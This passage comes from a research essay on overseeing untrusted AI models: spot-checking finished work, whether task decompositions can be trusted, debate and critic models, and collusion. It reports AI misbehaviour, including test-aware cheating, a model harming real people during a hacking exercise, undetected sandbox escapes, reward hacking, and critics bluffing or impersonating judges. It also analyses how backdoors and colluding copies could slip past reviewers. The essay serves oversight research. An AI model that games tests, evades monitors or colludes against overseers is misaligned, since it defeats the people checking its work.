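Such limits work even if $F$ is zero and the model knows everything about the checks. A company could similarly restrict how many files a coding model may change and withhold information that is mostly useful for sabotage. But a programmer often needs the same information to protect a payment system as to attack it, so withholding it probably has limited use in the code review.

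### What recent models notice

Recent models are often aware that they might be in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The institute's technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

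This *evaluation awareness* sometimes affects behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) discusses an internal audit in which Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity as well as its output. A judge model found that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

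In a small experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, Fable 5.2 cheats less when it expects somebody to look, which makes deterrence more plausible but test results less reliable.

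A model that always suspects a test can't use its suspicion to tell tests from real work, so the 96% figure is less alarming than it sounds. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) stresses *deployment awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that its work is real. A misaligned model might misbehave only when it is sure that its work is real.

How much the 96% matters therefore depends on how often the model also suspects it is being tested when the work is real. Suppose one job in ten is a test, tests catch all cheating, and the model suspects it is being tested in 96% of the tests. The table below shows what it would take to deter the model from cheating in jobs where it suspects nothing.

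| Share of real jobs in which the model suspects a test | Chance that a job is a test when it suspects nothing | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 10% | 9 |
| 90% | 4.3% | 22.5 |
| 50% | 0.9% | 112.5 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 214 |

So overseers need to know both rates. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) also examined how well models can distinguish the two situations, using simulated research work inside an AI lab.

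Brazilek and Ornament suggest making real deployments look more like safety tests, so that a misaligned model is never sure whether it is being tested. One risk is that a model does something harmful because it thinks the situation isn't real. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. The model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

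*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its stated belief may therefore have been more an excuse than a cause, but in either case, doubt about whether the targets were real didn't restrain it.

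### Sampling finished work

The code reviewer can avoid most of this by sampling finished work. All 100 parts are real, so the model has no artificial test to recognise. The reviewer draws the sample after the model has handed in the parts, so nothing in them can reveal which ones the reviewer will read. Suspecting a check in 96% of cases, or in all of them, doesn't help the model predict the draw. The reviewer can even announce the 10% rate, since deterrence depends on the model believing it.

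This hides which parts the reviewer will read, but it doesn't increase the penalty for getting caught. If that penalty is less than nine times what the model would gain from a backdoor, the model may still take the risk.

Sampling finished work also can't undo harm that the model causes while it is working. A later check of the records might have revealed what Mythos 5 did in the hacking exercise, but only after it had affected people outside the test. Preventing such harm requires monitoring the model as it acts, and current monitors miss a lot. In the weakest of the UK institute's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. According to 凤凰网科技, the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched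 off. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning.

A model that can't predict which parts the reviewer will read may still predict which flaws the reviewer won't recognise. If reviewers recognise half of the backdoors they read, the chance of catching a single one falls from 10% to 5%, and the penalty needed to deter the model rises from nine to 19 times the gain. If they never recognise a certain kind of backdoor, no penalty will deter the model from using it. Reviewers can miss cheating even when they have reason to suspect it. When peralice skimmed Fable 5.2 runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own solutions.

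## Whether a partition made by the model can be trusted

A model that can't predict which parts the reviewer will read still decides where each part begins and ends. A reviewer who read all 100 parts of the code change and judged each one correctly could still approve a change that does the wrong thing, because the parts may leave out something the job needed, or correct parts may be joined in the wrong way. The model may also have put everything that is hard to judge into a few parts that nobody can assess.

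### Something is missing

Suppose the change moves customers to a new login system, and the job includes deleting the old system's administrator passwords. If the model never makes a part that deletes them, all 100 parts can be flawless and the old passwords will still work. A random sample of any size will miss the omission, because the reviewer can only draw from parts that exist.

Something similar may have happened in an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People then answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, and the model combined everything into a final answer. The researchers tried this on 191 questions the model was least sure about. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages,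 18 points on very hard exam questions and 10 points on factual questions. It didn't rise on three datasets about detecting deception.

Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. If so, people could have answered every subtask correctly without considering whether the AI was deceptive. The evidence is limited because each deception dataset contributed only about ten questions.

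Summarising a part can also lose information. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) describes a tool that checks programs piece by piece, using summaries written by a language model. If a summary omits a condition, such as "call this only after checking the user's identity", later steps can amplify the error. Its results were mixed. On one set of test programs, working piece by piece cut Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's false positives from 307 to 183 but raised its false negatives from 4 to 25. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, false positives fell from 153 to 96, and there were no false negatives either way.

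### Sound parts, joined wrongly

*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI agent that has to book a restaurant for a group. The agent splits the job into three functions, which ask a person which restaurants they like, find a restaurant that suits everybody, and book a table. A sensible program asks everyone, finds a restaurant they all like and books once. A bad program books a table at every restaurant anyone mentions and then looks for one that suits everybody. Both programs use the same three functions, so a reviewer who checks only the functions can't tell the programs apart.

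Mai and colleagues want to train a very capable planner to split tasks that a human-level AI can't judge as a whole. The human-level AI solves each subtask and rates the solution, and the planner joins the solutions. An automatic checker tests whether the result is correct. The planner's reward is the checker's score plus the sum of the ratings, so nothing in it measures whether the joined solution respects human values.

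The proposal therefore depends on what they call *part-to-complete generalisation*, the hypothesis that if the solutions to the subtasks are aligned with human values, the complete solution will be too. They hope that the planner will learn the intent behind the ratings and apply it when joining the parts. They have not yet tested this, but suggest doing so on expert tasks, with non-experts giving feedback on the parts.

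The hypothesis is plausible for a model that is trying to help. An untrusted model might understand the intent but not share it. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't directly address a model's internal objectives.

Reading more parts is an inefficient way to find bad joins. Suppose one part of the code change writes customer names to a log and another publishes the log. Each is reasonable alone. A reviewer who reads ten random parts will read both with probability

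$$\frac{10}{100}\times\frac{9}{99}\approx 0.9\%,$$

and would still have to notice the connection. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 parts, and some flaws need three or more parts to appear.

An overall assessment can be badly wrong even when every result behind it is correct, because the results may not be independent. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI model is not scheming. Suppose a company starts with even odds that the model is safe, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become $2^{10}$ to 1, which leaves a 0.1% chance of scheming. If all ten results follow from one shared assumption, they may count as only one piece of evidence, which would make the odds 2 to 1 and leave a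 33% chance of scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen even if no model is sabotaging the research. They think existing oversight protocols can't yet handle it, because most assume the parts are easy to recombine.

Kotawala (2026) measured a simpler version of the problem in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*. One component of an AI system might give a project a 60% chance of finishing by June, while another gives it a 50% chance of finishing by July. Either estimate could be reasonable alone, but they can't both be right. In 1,876 groups of linked claims from four language models, the combined probabilities broke the rules of probability between 33% and 94% of the time.

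### Parts that nobody can judge

Splitting a task may not remove the hard judgements. One subtask of a safety assessment might be deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about such questions. They think a split is still useful if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole task.

A partition can fail this test while looking thorough. The code change might have 99 routine parts and one that contains a new encryption scheme. A reviewer who reads ten parts at random will probably see only routine code. If the sample includes the encryption scheme, the reviewer may find nothing wrong with it because they don't know what to look for. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* warns that an untrusted model can split an easy question into parts that nobody can settle.

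Making every part simpler is only a partial solution. Mai and colleagues point out that simpler subtasks move more of the complicated logic into the step that joins them. They recommend subtasks that take roughly human-level intelligence to understand and verify.

### What the proofs take for granted

Prover-estimator debate might seem to deal with untrusted partitions, since the proposer writes the subclaims and the theorem still limits what it can gain by lying. But its designers give all parties a rule, $M_D$, for combining the answers. If the subclaims $y_1,\dots,y_q$ have answers $z_1,\dots,z_q$, the answer to the original claim $x$ is

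$$M_D(x,\,y_1,\dots,y_q,\,z_1,\dots,z_q).$$

In the simplest case, the claim is that a long computation is correct, and the two subclaims are that its first half is correct and that its second half is correct. The rule returns "yes" if both answers are yes.

Nobody has a rule like this for deciding whether a code change is safe. If the proposer could supply its own rule, it could make ten true but irrelevant subclaims and assert that together they imply the change is safe. The estimator would correctly give each subclaim a high probability, and a person who checked one would confirm it. The proposer could instead make the inference a subclaim, such as "if these ten things are true, the change is safe". Someone would then have to judge that subclaim, which may be as hard as judging the whole change.

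Even with a fixed rule, it is easy to misjudge how errors in the parts affect the whole. The first version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and fixed it.

The spot-check protocols also start from an agreed procedure. In the protocols of Chen and colleagues, the model and the overseer both receive a description of the computation, including where it needs a person's judgement. Guan and colleagues have the overseer read the whole description once and reuse what it learned for many inputs. These proofs can show that a model followed the procedure and that most of its answers were right, but not that the procedure contained the right questions. In the example of the contract graded by 20,000 judgements, if none of the questions covers who will own the company's patents, every answer can be correct and the grade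 still misleading. Robustness doesn't help, because it only protects against wrong answers to the questions in the procedure.

If a model decides for itself how to split a task and the overseer can't check the split, the overseer has no agreed procedure. Chen and colleagues leave this case open.

### Training models to split tasks

Researchers have begun to train models to split tasks, mostly to solve harder problems rather than to make the work easier to oversee. In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to divide a programming problem into at most six functions and describe each one. Another copy wrote eight versions of each function without seeing the others. Six functions with eight versions each can be combined into $8^6 = 262{,}144$ programs. They tested 512 of these combinations per split and rewarded the models when a complete program passed.

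The table shows the share of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved on the LiveCodeBench coding benchmark, for a given amount of generated text.

| Tokens per problem | Standard reinforcement learning | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 25% |
| 50,000 | 38% | 40% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 44% |
| 500,000 | 44% | 48% |

So splitting helped when the model could make many attempts, and hurt when it could make only a few.

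During training, the model used fewer and fewer functions, which Decugis and colleagues describe as a form of reward hacking. With only one function, the work is not split at all. Simple bonuses based on the number of functions also led to reward hacking. This is a concern for oversight because a reward based only on the finished product does not encourage a model to keep the parts small enough for a person to review.

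*SCOPE* (2026) fits the split to a weaker model by turning a written policy into yes-or-no questions and further splitting any that the weaker model can't answer accurately. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest raised accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points with ordinary optimised prompts, but by only 9 with *SCOPE*, so a good split made up for much of the difference in ability. This is encouraging for weak overseers, but the method needs examples with known answers to detect when the weaker model is wrong. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) has a similar requirement, because it rewards a proposed subgoal according to how well a fixed program-writing model can then reproduce a reference program.

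The clearest evidence that a model can solve every part of a problem and still fail to solve the whole comes from mathematics. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write a roadmap of intermediate steps for each of 354 problems. They tested six other models on each step alone, then on the whole problem with no help, with the roadmap, and with both the roadmap and the answers to its steps. Models got eight attempts at each of these tasks. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, a model could solve every step but never the whole problem, even when given all the intermediate answers. Excluding likely grading errors, the range was 24% to 37%.

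In one case, Qwen3-8B solved both steps in all eight attempts, but it still failed the whole problem eight times when given both answers. Given the same answers, gpt-oss-20b solved the whole problem six times out of eight.

These percentages overstate how common this failure is, because the researchers chose problems on which one model had solved the steps but failed the whole. They also left the final joining step out of the roadmap, since it would have given away the answer. Still, the results show that an overseer can't infer a model's performance on a whole task from its performance on the parts.

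None of these experiments tests whether human values carry over from the parts to the whole. A follow-up project to the proposal by Mai and colleagues, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, is meant to study this but so far lists only a position paper and a talk.

### Fixing how the parts fit together

The overseer could decide how the parts will be joined and let the model fill them in. Mai and colleagues suggest allowing only simple structures, such as trees or fixed sequences. In the restaurant example, they would ban loops inside loops, which rules out the program that books every restaurant on every guest's list. But a program with a single loop could still book each guest's first choice, so six guests could end up with six tables.

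A fixed rule works better than a language model when the overseer can state exactly what a valid combination looks like. Kotawala asked another language model to combine the inconsistent probabilities, but this didn't fix the inconsistency. A fixed mathematical procedure did, by moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set. But someone first had to specify how the claims were related, and consistent probabilities can still be wrong.

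For the code change, the overseer could specify which parts may read customer data and which may send anything outside the company. This would stop the log from leaking customer names without anyone reading all 4,950 pairs. But the overseer has to anticipate the kind of harm, and a strict design may rule out the best solution. Mai and colleagues also suggest having a human-level AI judge a summary of the complete solution, which could reveal an unexpected join if the summary describes it accurately.

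### Redoing some of the work

An overseer could do a randomly chosen part itself and compare the result with the model's. It would need to be able to do the part and to tell harmless differences from serious ones, since even two good programmers rarely write the same code. If the overseer accepts the model's description of the part, it also can't learn from the comparison whether the model divided the job properly.

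An overseer would learn more by starting from the original request than from the model's parts. Suppose the request contains 200 requirements and the model's parts leave out ten of them. An overseer who draws 20 requirements at random and looks for the code that meets each one has a 66% chance of finding an omission. If only one requirement is missing, the chance is 10%. This check depends on having a complete list of requirements written by someone other than the model. If the list doesn't say that the old passwords must be deleted, for example, the overseer won't look for the code that deletes them.

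### Splitting before the draw

The model could also have to split the job before it knows which parts it will do itself. It then can't save the easy parts for itself and leave the hard ones to others. If the parts have difficulties $d_1,\dots,d_n$ and the model receives $k$ of them at random, the difficulty it can expect is

$$\frac{k}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i,$$

which doesn't depend on how it divided the total. As with a coin toss between two pieces of cake, the draw removes the reason to cut unfairly without creating a reason to cut fairly. A model that wants to avoid the risk of receiving an impossible part would spread the difficulty out, but only if it cares about failing.

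The overseer must also prevent the model from changing the split after the draw, which it can do by storing the split. Asking about each part with the rewinding method of Guan and colleagues would make contradictions between parts more likely to show. None of this exposes a split that was bad from the start. If every part omits the old passwords, they will be missing whichever parts the model receives.

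### Choosing between rival partitions

Two models could each submit a complete partition, and the overseer could pick one. This is *final-offer arbitration*, which Stevens proposed in 1966 for settling disputes. The arbitrator has to choose one side's final offer and can't impose a compromise. Under ordinary arbitration, parties may hold out for extreme terms because they expect the arbitrator to choose terms in between. Under final-offer arbitration, an extreme offer risks losing to a more reasonable one.

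How reasonable the offers are depends on how well the parties can predict the arbitrator. Suppose two models disagree about how many of the reviewer's ten readings should go to the login code. One proposes a low number $a$ and the other a high number $b$, and the overseer picks whichever is closer to its own view. If both models think this view follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, each balances a better number against a lower chance of winning, and the gap between the offers settles at

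$$b-a=\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 2.5\,\sigma.$$

The proposals differ by 2.5 readings with $\sigma = 1$ and by 5 with $\sigma = 2$. If the models can predict the overseer almost perfectly, both proposals will be close to the number the overseer already favours, which may be far too low if the overseer doesn't realise how risky the login code is.

A partition also involves many decisions at once. *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration* (Powers, 2015) compares picking a whole package with picking the better offer on each issue. Powers argues that with two numerical issues, both sides do best to make all their offers reasonable, whereas some critics worry that a party will slip an outrageous demand into an otherwise attractive package.

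An overseer choosing between partitions usually has to accept one in full, because parts from different partitions may overlap or leave gaps. Powers's result is only mildly reassuring, since a reviewer can't read all 100 parts the way an arbitrator can see both numbers in an offer. The overseer also has to pick one of the two partitions even if neither includes deleting the old passwords. It could learn more by comparing them before choosing, because anything that appears in only one may have been wrongly left out of the other.

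## Whether a second model is independent, diligent and strong enough

An overseer who compares two models' partitions, or lets one model challenge the other's work, needs the second model to notice what the first has left out or hidden. Chen and colleagues doubt that overseers can rely on this. They argue that debate requires two models with equal computational abilities and the right incentives, at least one of which must be truthful. They worry most about the last requirement, because it depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute.

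The usual defence is that the overseer doesn't need to find a truthful model, because the reward gives the rival a reason to report the truth. In a zero-sum game, the rival gains whatever the proposer loses. If the proposer hides a backdoor in part 17 of the code change, the rival does best by pointing to part 17, whether or not it is otherwise honest. This addresses the rival's motive if the reward outweighs anything the rival could get by staying silent. It doesn't help if the rival is too weak to find the backdoor, has the same blind spots as the proposer, or has stopped looking.

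### Debaters who are told what to argue

Many experiments with AI debaters can't show whether a second model is independent, diligent and strong enough, because the researchers told each model which answer to defend. They test whether debate persuades a weaker judge of the true answer, not whether a rival that is free to choose its side would find the flaw in the other model's answer.

Early results were mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Khan and colleagues found gains in 2024 when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues found weak or no gains that same year when the judge could see everything. Some of the gains in Khan's study probably came from debaters quoting the hidden passage. The code reviewer's situation is like that of Kenton's judge, since all 100 parts are available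 to read.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to scoring a protocol by how often the judge is right. A judge who believed whatever Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue would provide no oversight, but would have been right on over 90% of the school maths questions they tried, because the model usually chose the right answer. Their benchmark instead measures a model's incentive to tell the truth, by comparing how strongly the judge believes truthful and lying models.

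In a demonstration with 100 questions, GPT-4o mini was the judge and only the debaters had a calculator. Debate gave models the strongest incentive to tell the truth. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model, did worse than having the judge ignore the model. Longer debates made no significant difference. The demonstration used one judge and easy questions, and the models lied because the researchers told them to.

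Debate also helped people in a more recent study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about them, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, but it didn't improve when a single model argued for one of the statements.

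The low starting point is partly by design, since about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Still, 58% is only slightly better than a coin toss. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall may have been due to chance.

### How far behind the checker can be

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when the overseer is weaker than the model it oversees. They had many models play four games, each in both roles, and gave every model separate Elo ratings as overseer and as evader. Under this system, which comes from chess, an overseer rated $E_G$ beats an evader rated $E_H$ with probability

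$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer rated 400 points lower than the evader wins one game in 11. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, as measured by a public leaderboard. Whether a gain in general ability helps the overseer or the evader more depends on the game.

They used the fitted lines to estimate the success of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table gives their estimates for a target model 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success.

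| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the secret opponent | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further for stronger targets. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is almost no better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

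Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to the code review, and the only one in which a weaker model has to find a flaw that a stronger one planted in its own work. The 10% estimate is probably too pessimistic for the models tested. Even the strongest evaders barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers, so the estimate extends the fitted lines beyond the games' results. More capable models also didn't hide their backdoors better. They won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and that advantage can't keep growing once nearly all of them work. However, the programs were short, and Engels and colleagues note that real attacks can be spread over many files.

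Elasky and colleagues studied a different gap, between the rival and the judge. In their experiments, one copy of a model, the proposer, solved a problem, and another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. This setup is much closer to the chooser's role than an assigned debate, because the critic has to decide whether anything is wrong and what to point to. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. The table shows the gains from debate over letting the proposer argue alone. They are measured in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

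| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked the solution itself, without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | None | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | None | 67% | 53% |

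Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. It was not enough for the critic to be better at solving the problems, which was true of all five pairs. In the last two pairs, the judges also checked less once there was a critic, and tended to summarise its objections instead of testing them. (The percentages come from samples of the judges' correct verdicts.)

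With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two conditions from each other or from general ability. But the pattern suggests what an overseer could measure before adding a critic. A critic is unlikely to help if it isn't better than the overseer at recognising bad code, or if the overseer won't check what it points out.

In the three successful pairs, the judge ended up about as accurate as the critic. This is encouraging for critics that try to be accurate, as these did, but the experiment doesn't show how well the same judges would resist a critic that tried to mislead them.

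### Two models with the same blind spots

A rival can be as capable as the proposer and still miss a flaw because it makes the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap. They start from an existing measure called error consistency. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the share expected from independent models with the same accuracies. For two models that are each 90% accurate, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$. Error consistency is then

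$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

which is zero if the models err independently and 1 if they always err on the same questions.

This makes a large difference to what a second reviewer is worth. If two models each miss a share $q$ of flaws, the chance that both miss a given flaw is

$$q^2+k\,q(1-q).$$

With $q=20\%$, both models miss 4% of flaws if their misses are independent, 12% if $k=0.5$, and 20% if $k=1$, when the second model catches nothing the first one missed.

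Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for the models' confidence and to count different wrong answers as disagreement. They applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

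Similarity also affects judging. When Qwen2.5-72B marked free-text answers, it accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. In each of the five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge came from the same model family as the debaters.

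These studies cover accidental errors on multiple-choice questions, by models much weaker than today's. A deliberate flaw could be harder for the rival to catch, because the proposer chooses it. If the rival never recognises one kind of backdoor, a low average overlap in errors offers little protection. A proposer could look for such a backdoor by working out what it would miss itself, which is easiest if the rival is a copy.

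An overseer wants a rival that is as able as the proposer and independent of it, but these two goals conflict. The simplest way to get a rival of equal ability is to use a copy of the proposer, which is also the least independent rival available. A model from another developer may catch more of the proposer's mistakes, but it may also be weaker.

Carro and colleagues let panels of AI judges discuss a debate and found some evidence that mixing different models helps. In panels made up of one model, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse was true in mixed panels. However, none of the panel methods significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy.

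### Copies that want the same thing

A rival may also find the backdoor and say nothing. Suppose the proposer is trying to get the backdoor onto the company's servers, and the rival is a copy with the same goal. If the rival values that goal more than the reward for exposing the backdoor, it will lose the debate on purpose, even though the game is zero-sum in reward.

The copies may be able to coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the other will do by considering what it would do in the other's place. Keeping them on separate machines doesn't prevent this. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge, but they don't study the problem.

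The danger is greater in protocols that ask the models to agree, because two models with a common aim could reach a consensus on a false answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their differences step by step instead of trying to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. Weak judges may find a consensus easier to follow.

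Training can discourage collusion. Even if one model plays both sides, a developer can reward each role separately, so that training reinforces whatever helps the model win as critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model this way on competition-style maths problems. As proposer, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was $r$, the share of a weaker judge's votes that accepted the solution. As critic, it tried to show that the solution was wrong, and its reward was $1-r$. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even though it was instructed to confirm correct solutions.

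Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. At first, the critic often missed obvious errors or conceded to flawed maths. After training, the proposer did not follow its instruction and solved the problems about as accurately as in ordinary debate training.

This is the most direct evidence here that a zero-sum reward can stop models from colluding, but Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test. An instruction is much easier to train away than an aim the model has acquired. Models that understood their situation could also compete in training and collude later, when they were sure the work was real.

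### A critic that is paid to win

The critic's reward, $1-r$, rewards it whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic's objections kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces manipulation of the judge by default.

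Even with the limits, the critic learned to quibble about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words, the critic mostly bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and easily swayed the judge. Letting the proposer reply made up for much of this.

The critic helped overall, despite its tricks. When the proposer trained against the judge alone, it learned to insert comments posing as the judge, and about 90% of its answers contained them by 30% of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that result and the judge-only peak. These problems have checkable answers, unlike many oversight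 tasks.

Finding the truth and convincing the judge of it turned out to be different skills. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions accurately when they rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A rival that has found a backdoor in part 17 may therefore still lose to a proposer that argues more persuasively.

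It is unclear whether the critic itself needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that critics which didn't learn alongside the proposer were no better than having no critic. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques, then selecting the solutions the judge rated highest and the critiques that most lowered the judge's ratings. In these experiments, by contrast, adding a critic generally led to more accurate solutions, but selecting the strongest critiques brought no clear further gain. The main experiments used only 28 questions. A proposer that trains for many steps may also learn to exploit a fixed critic in ways that picking the best of 20 answers wouldn't reveal.

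### When checking rarely finds anything

Blockchains have a related problem with diligence, called the *verifier's dilemma*. Participants are supposed to rerun one another's computations, which takes time and electricity, and someone who finds a false result may earn a reward. If the checks work, nobody cheats, so there is nothing to find. Checkers then save money by not checking, which makes cheating safe again.

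Suppose a check costs the rival $c$, a share $f$ of jobs contain a flaw, the rival finds a flaw with probability $d$ if it looks, and each find earns $B$. Checking pays only if

$$f\,d\,B>c.$$

With $c=1$, $d=0.5$ and $B=100$, the rival checks only if more than 2% of jobs are flawed. It stops checking when the proposer cheats less often than this and resumes when cheating rises, so cheating tends to settle at around 2% instead of zero.

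Even if effort doesn't deter an AI model from checking, the company pays for its computing time and may cut back if the checks keep finding nothing. Training has a similar problem, because a model that almost never sees a real flaw gets little practice at finding one. Rewarding the critic whenever it wins, as in the maths experiments, keeps it looking for flaws, but if nearly all the work is sound, it can win only by misleading the judge.

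The experiments with critics hardly address this, because they involved many flaws. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the models used as proposers solved only 60% to 74% of the problems when working alone. Backdoors should be far rarer. If one job in 1,000 contains a backdoor and the critic wrongly objects to 2% of sound jobs, it will raise about 20 false alarms for every real backdoor, even if it never misses one. An overseer who investigates 20 false alarms in a row may not examine the next objection carefully.

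One remedy is for the overseer to plant flaws and reward the rival for finding them. In the example above, planting a flaw in 2% of jobs makes checking worthwhile even if the proposer never cheats. The expected reward is $0.02\times0.5\times100=1$ per job, exactly what the check costs. On average, the overseer therefore covers the full cost of checking, though it pays only when the rival finds a flaw. The overseer also learns how good the rival is at finding flaws. A rival that finds 45 of 50 planted flaws probably finds about 90% of flaws of that kind.

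The planted flaws have to look like real ones, and the overseer must remove them all before the code runs. An overseer who can't invent a subtle backdoor can't test whether the rival would find one. A third model could write the backdoors, but then the overseer would have to know whether that model can be trusted. Planted flaws can also expose a rival that stays silent to protect the proposer, but only if the rival can't tell them from the proposer's own. A copy of the proposer that recognises the proposer's way of writing code could report every planted flaw and let the real backdoor through.
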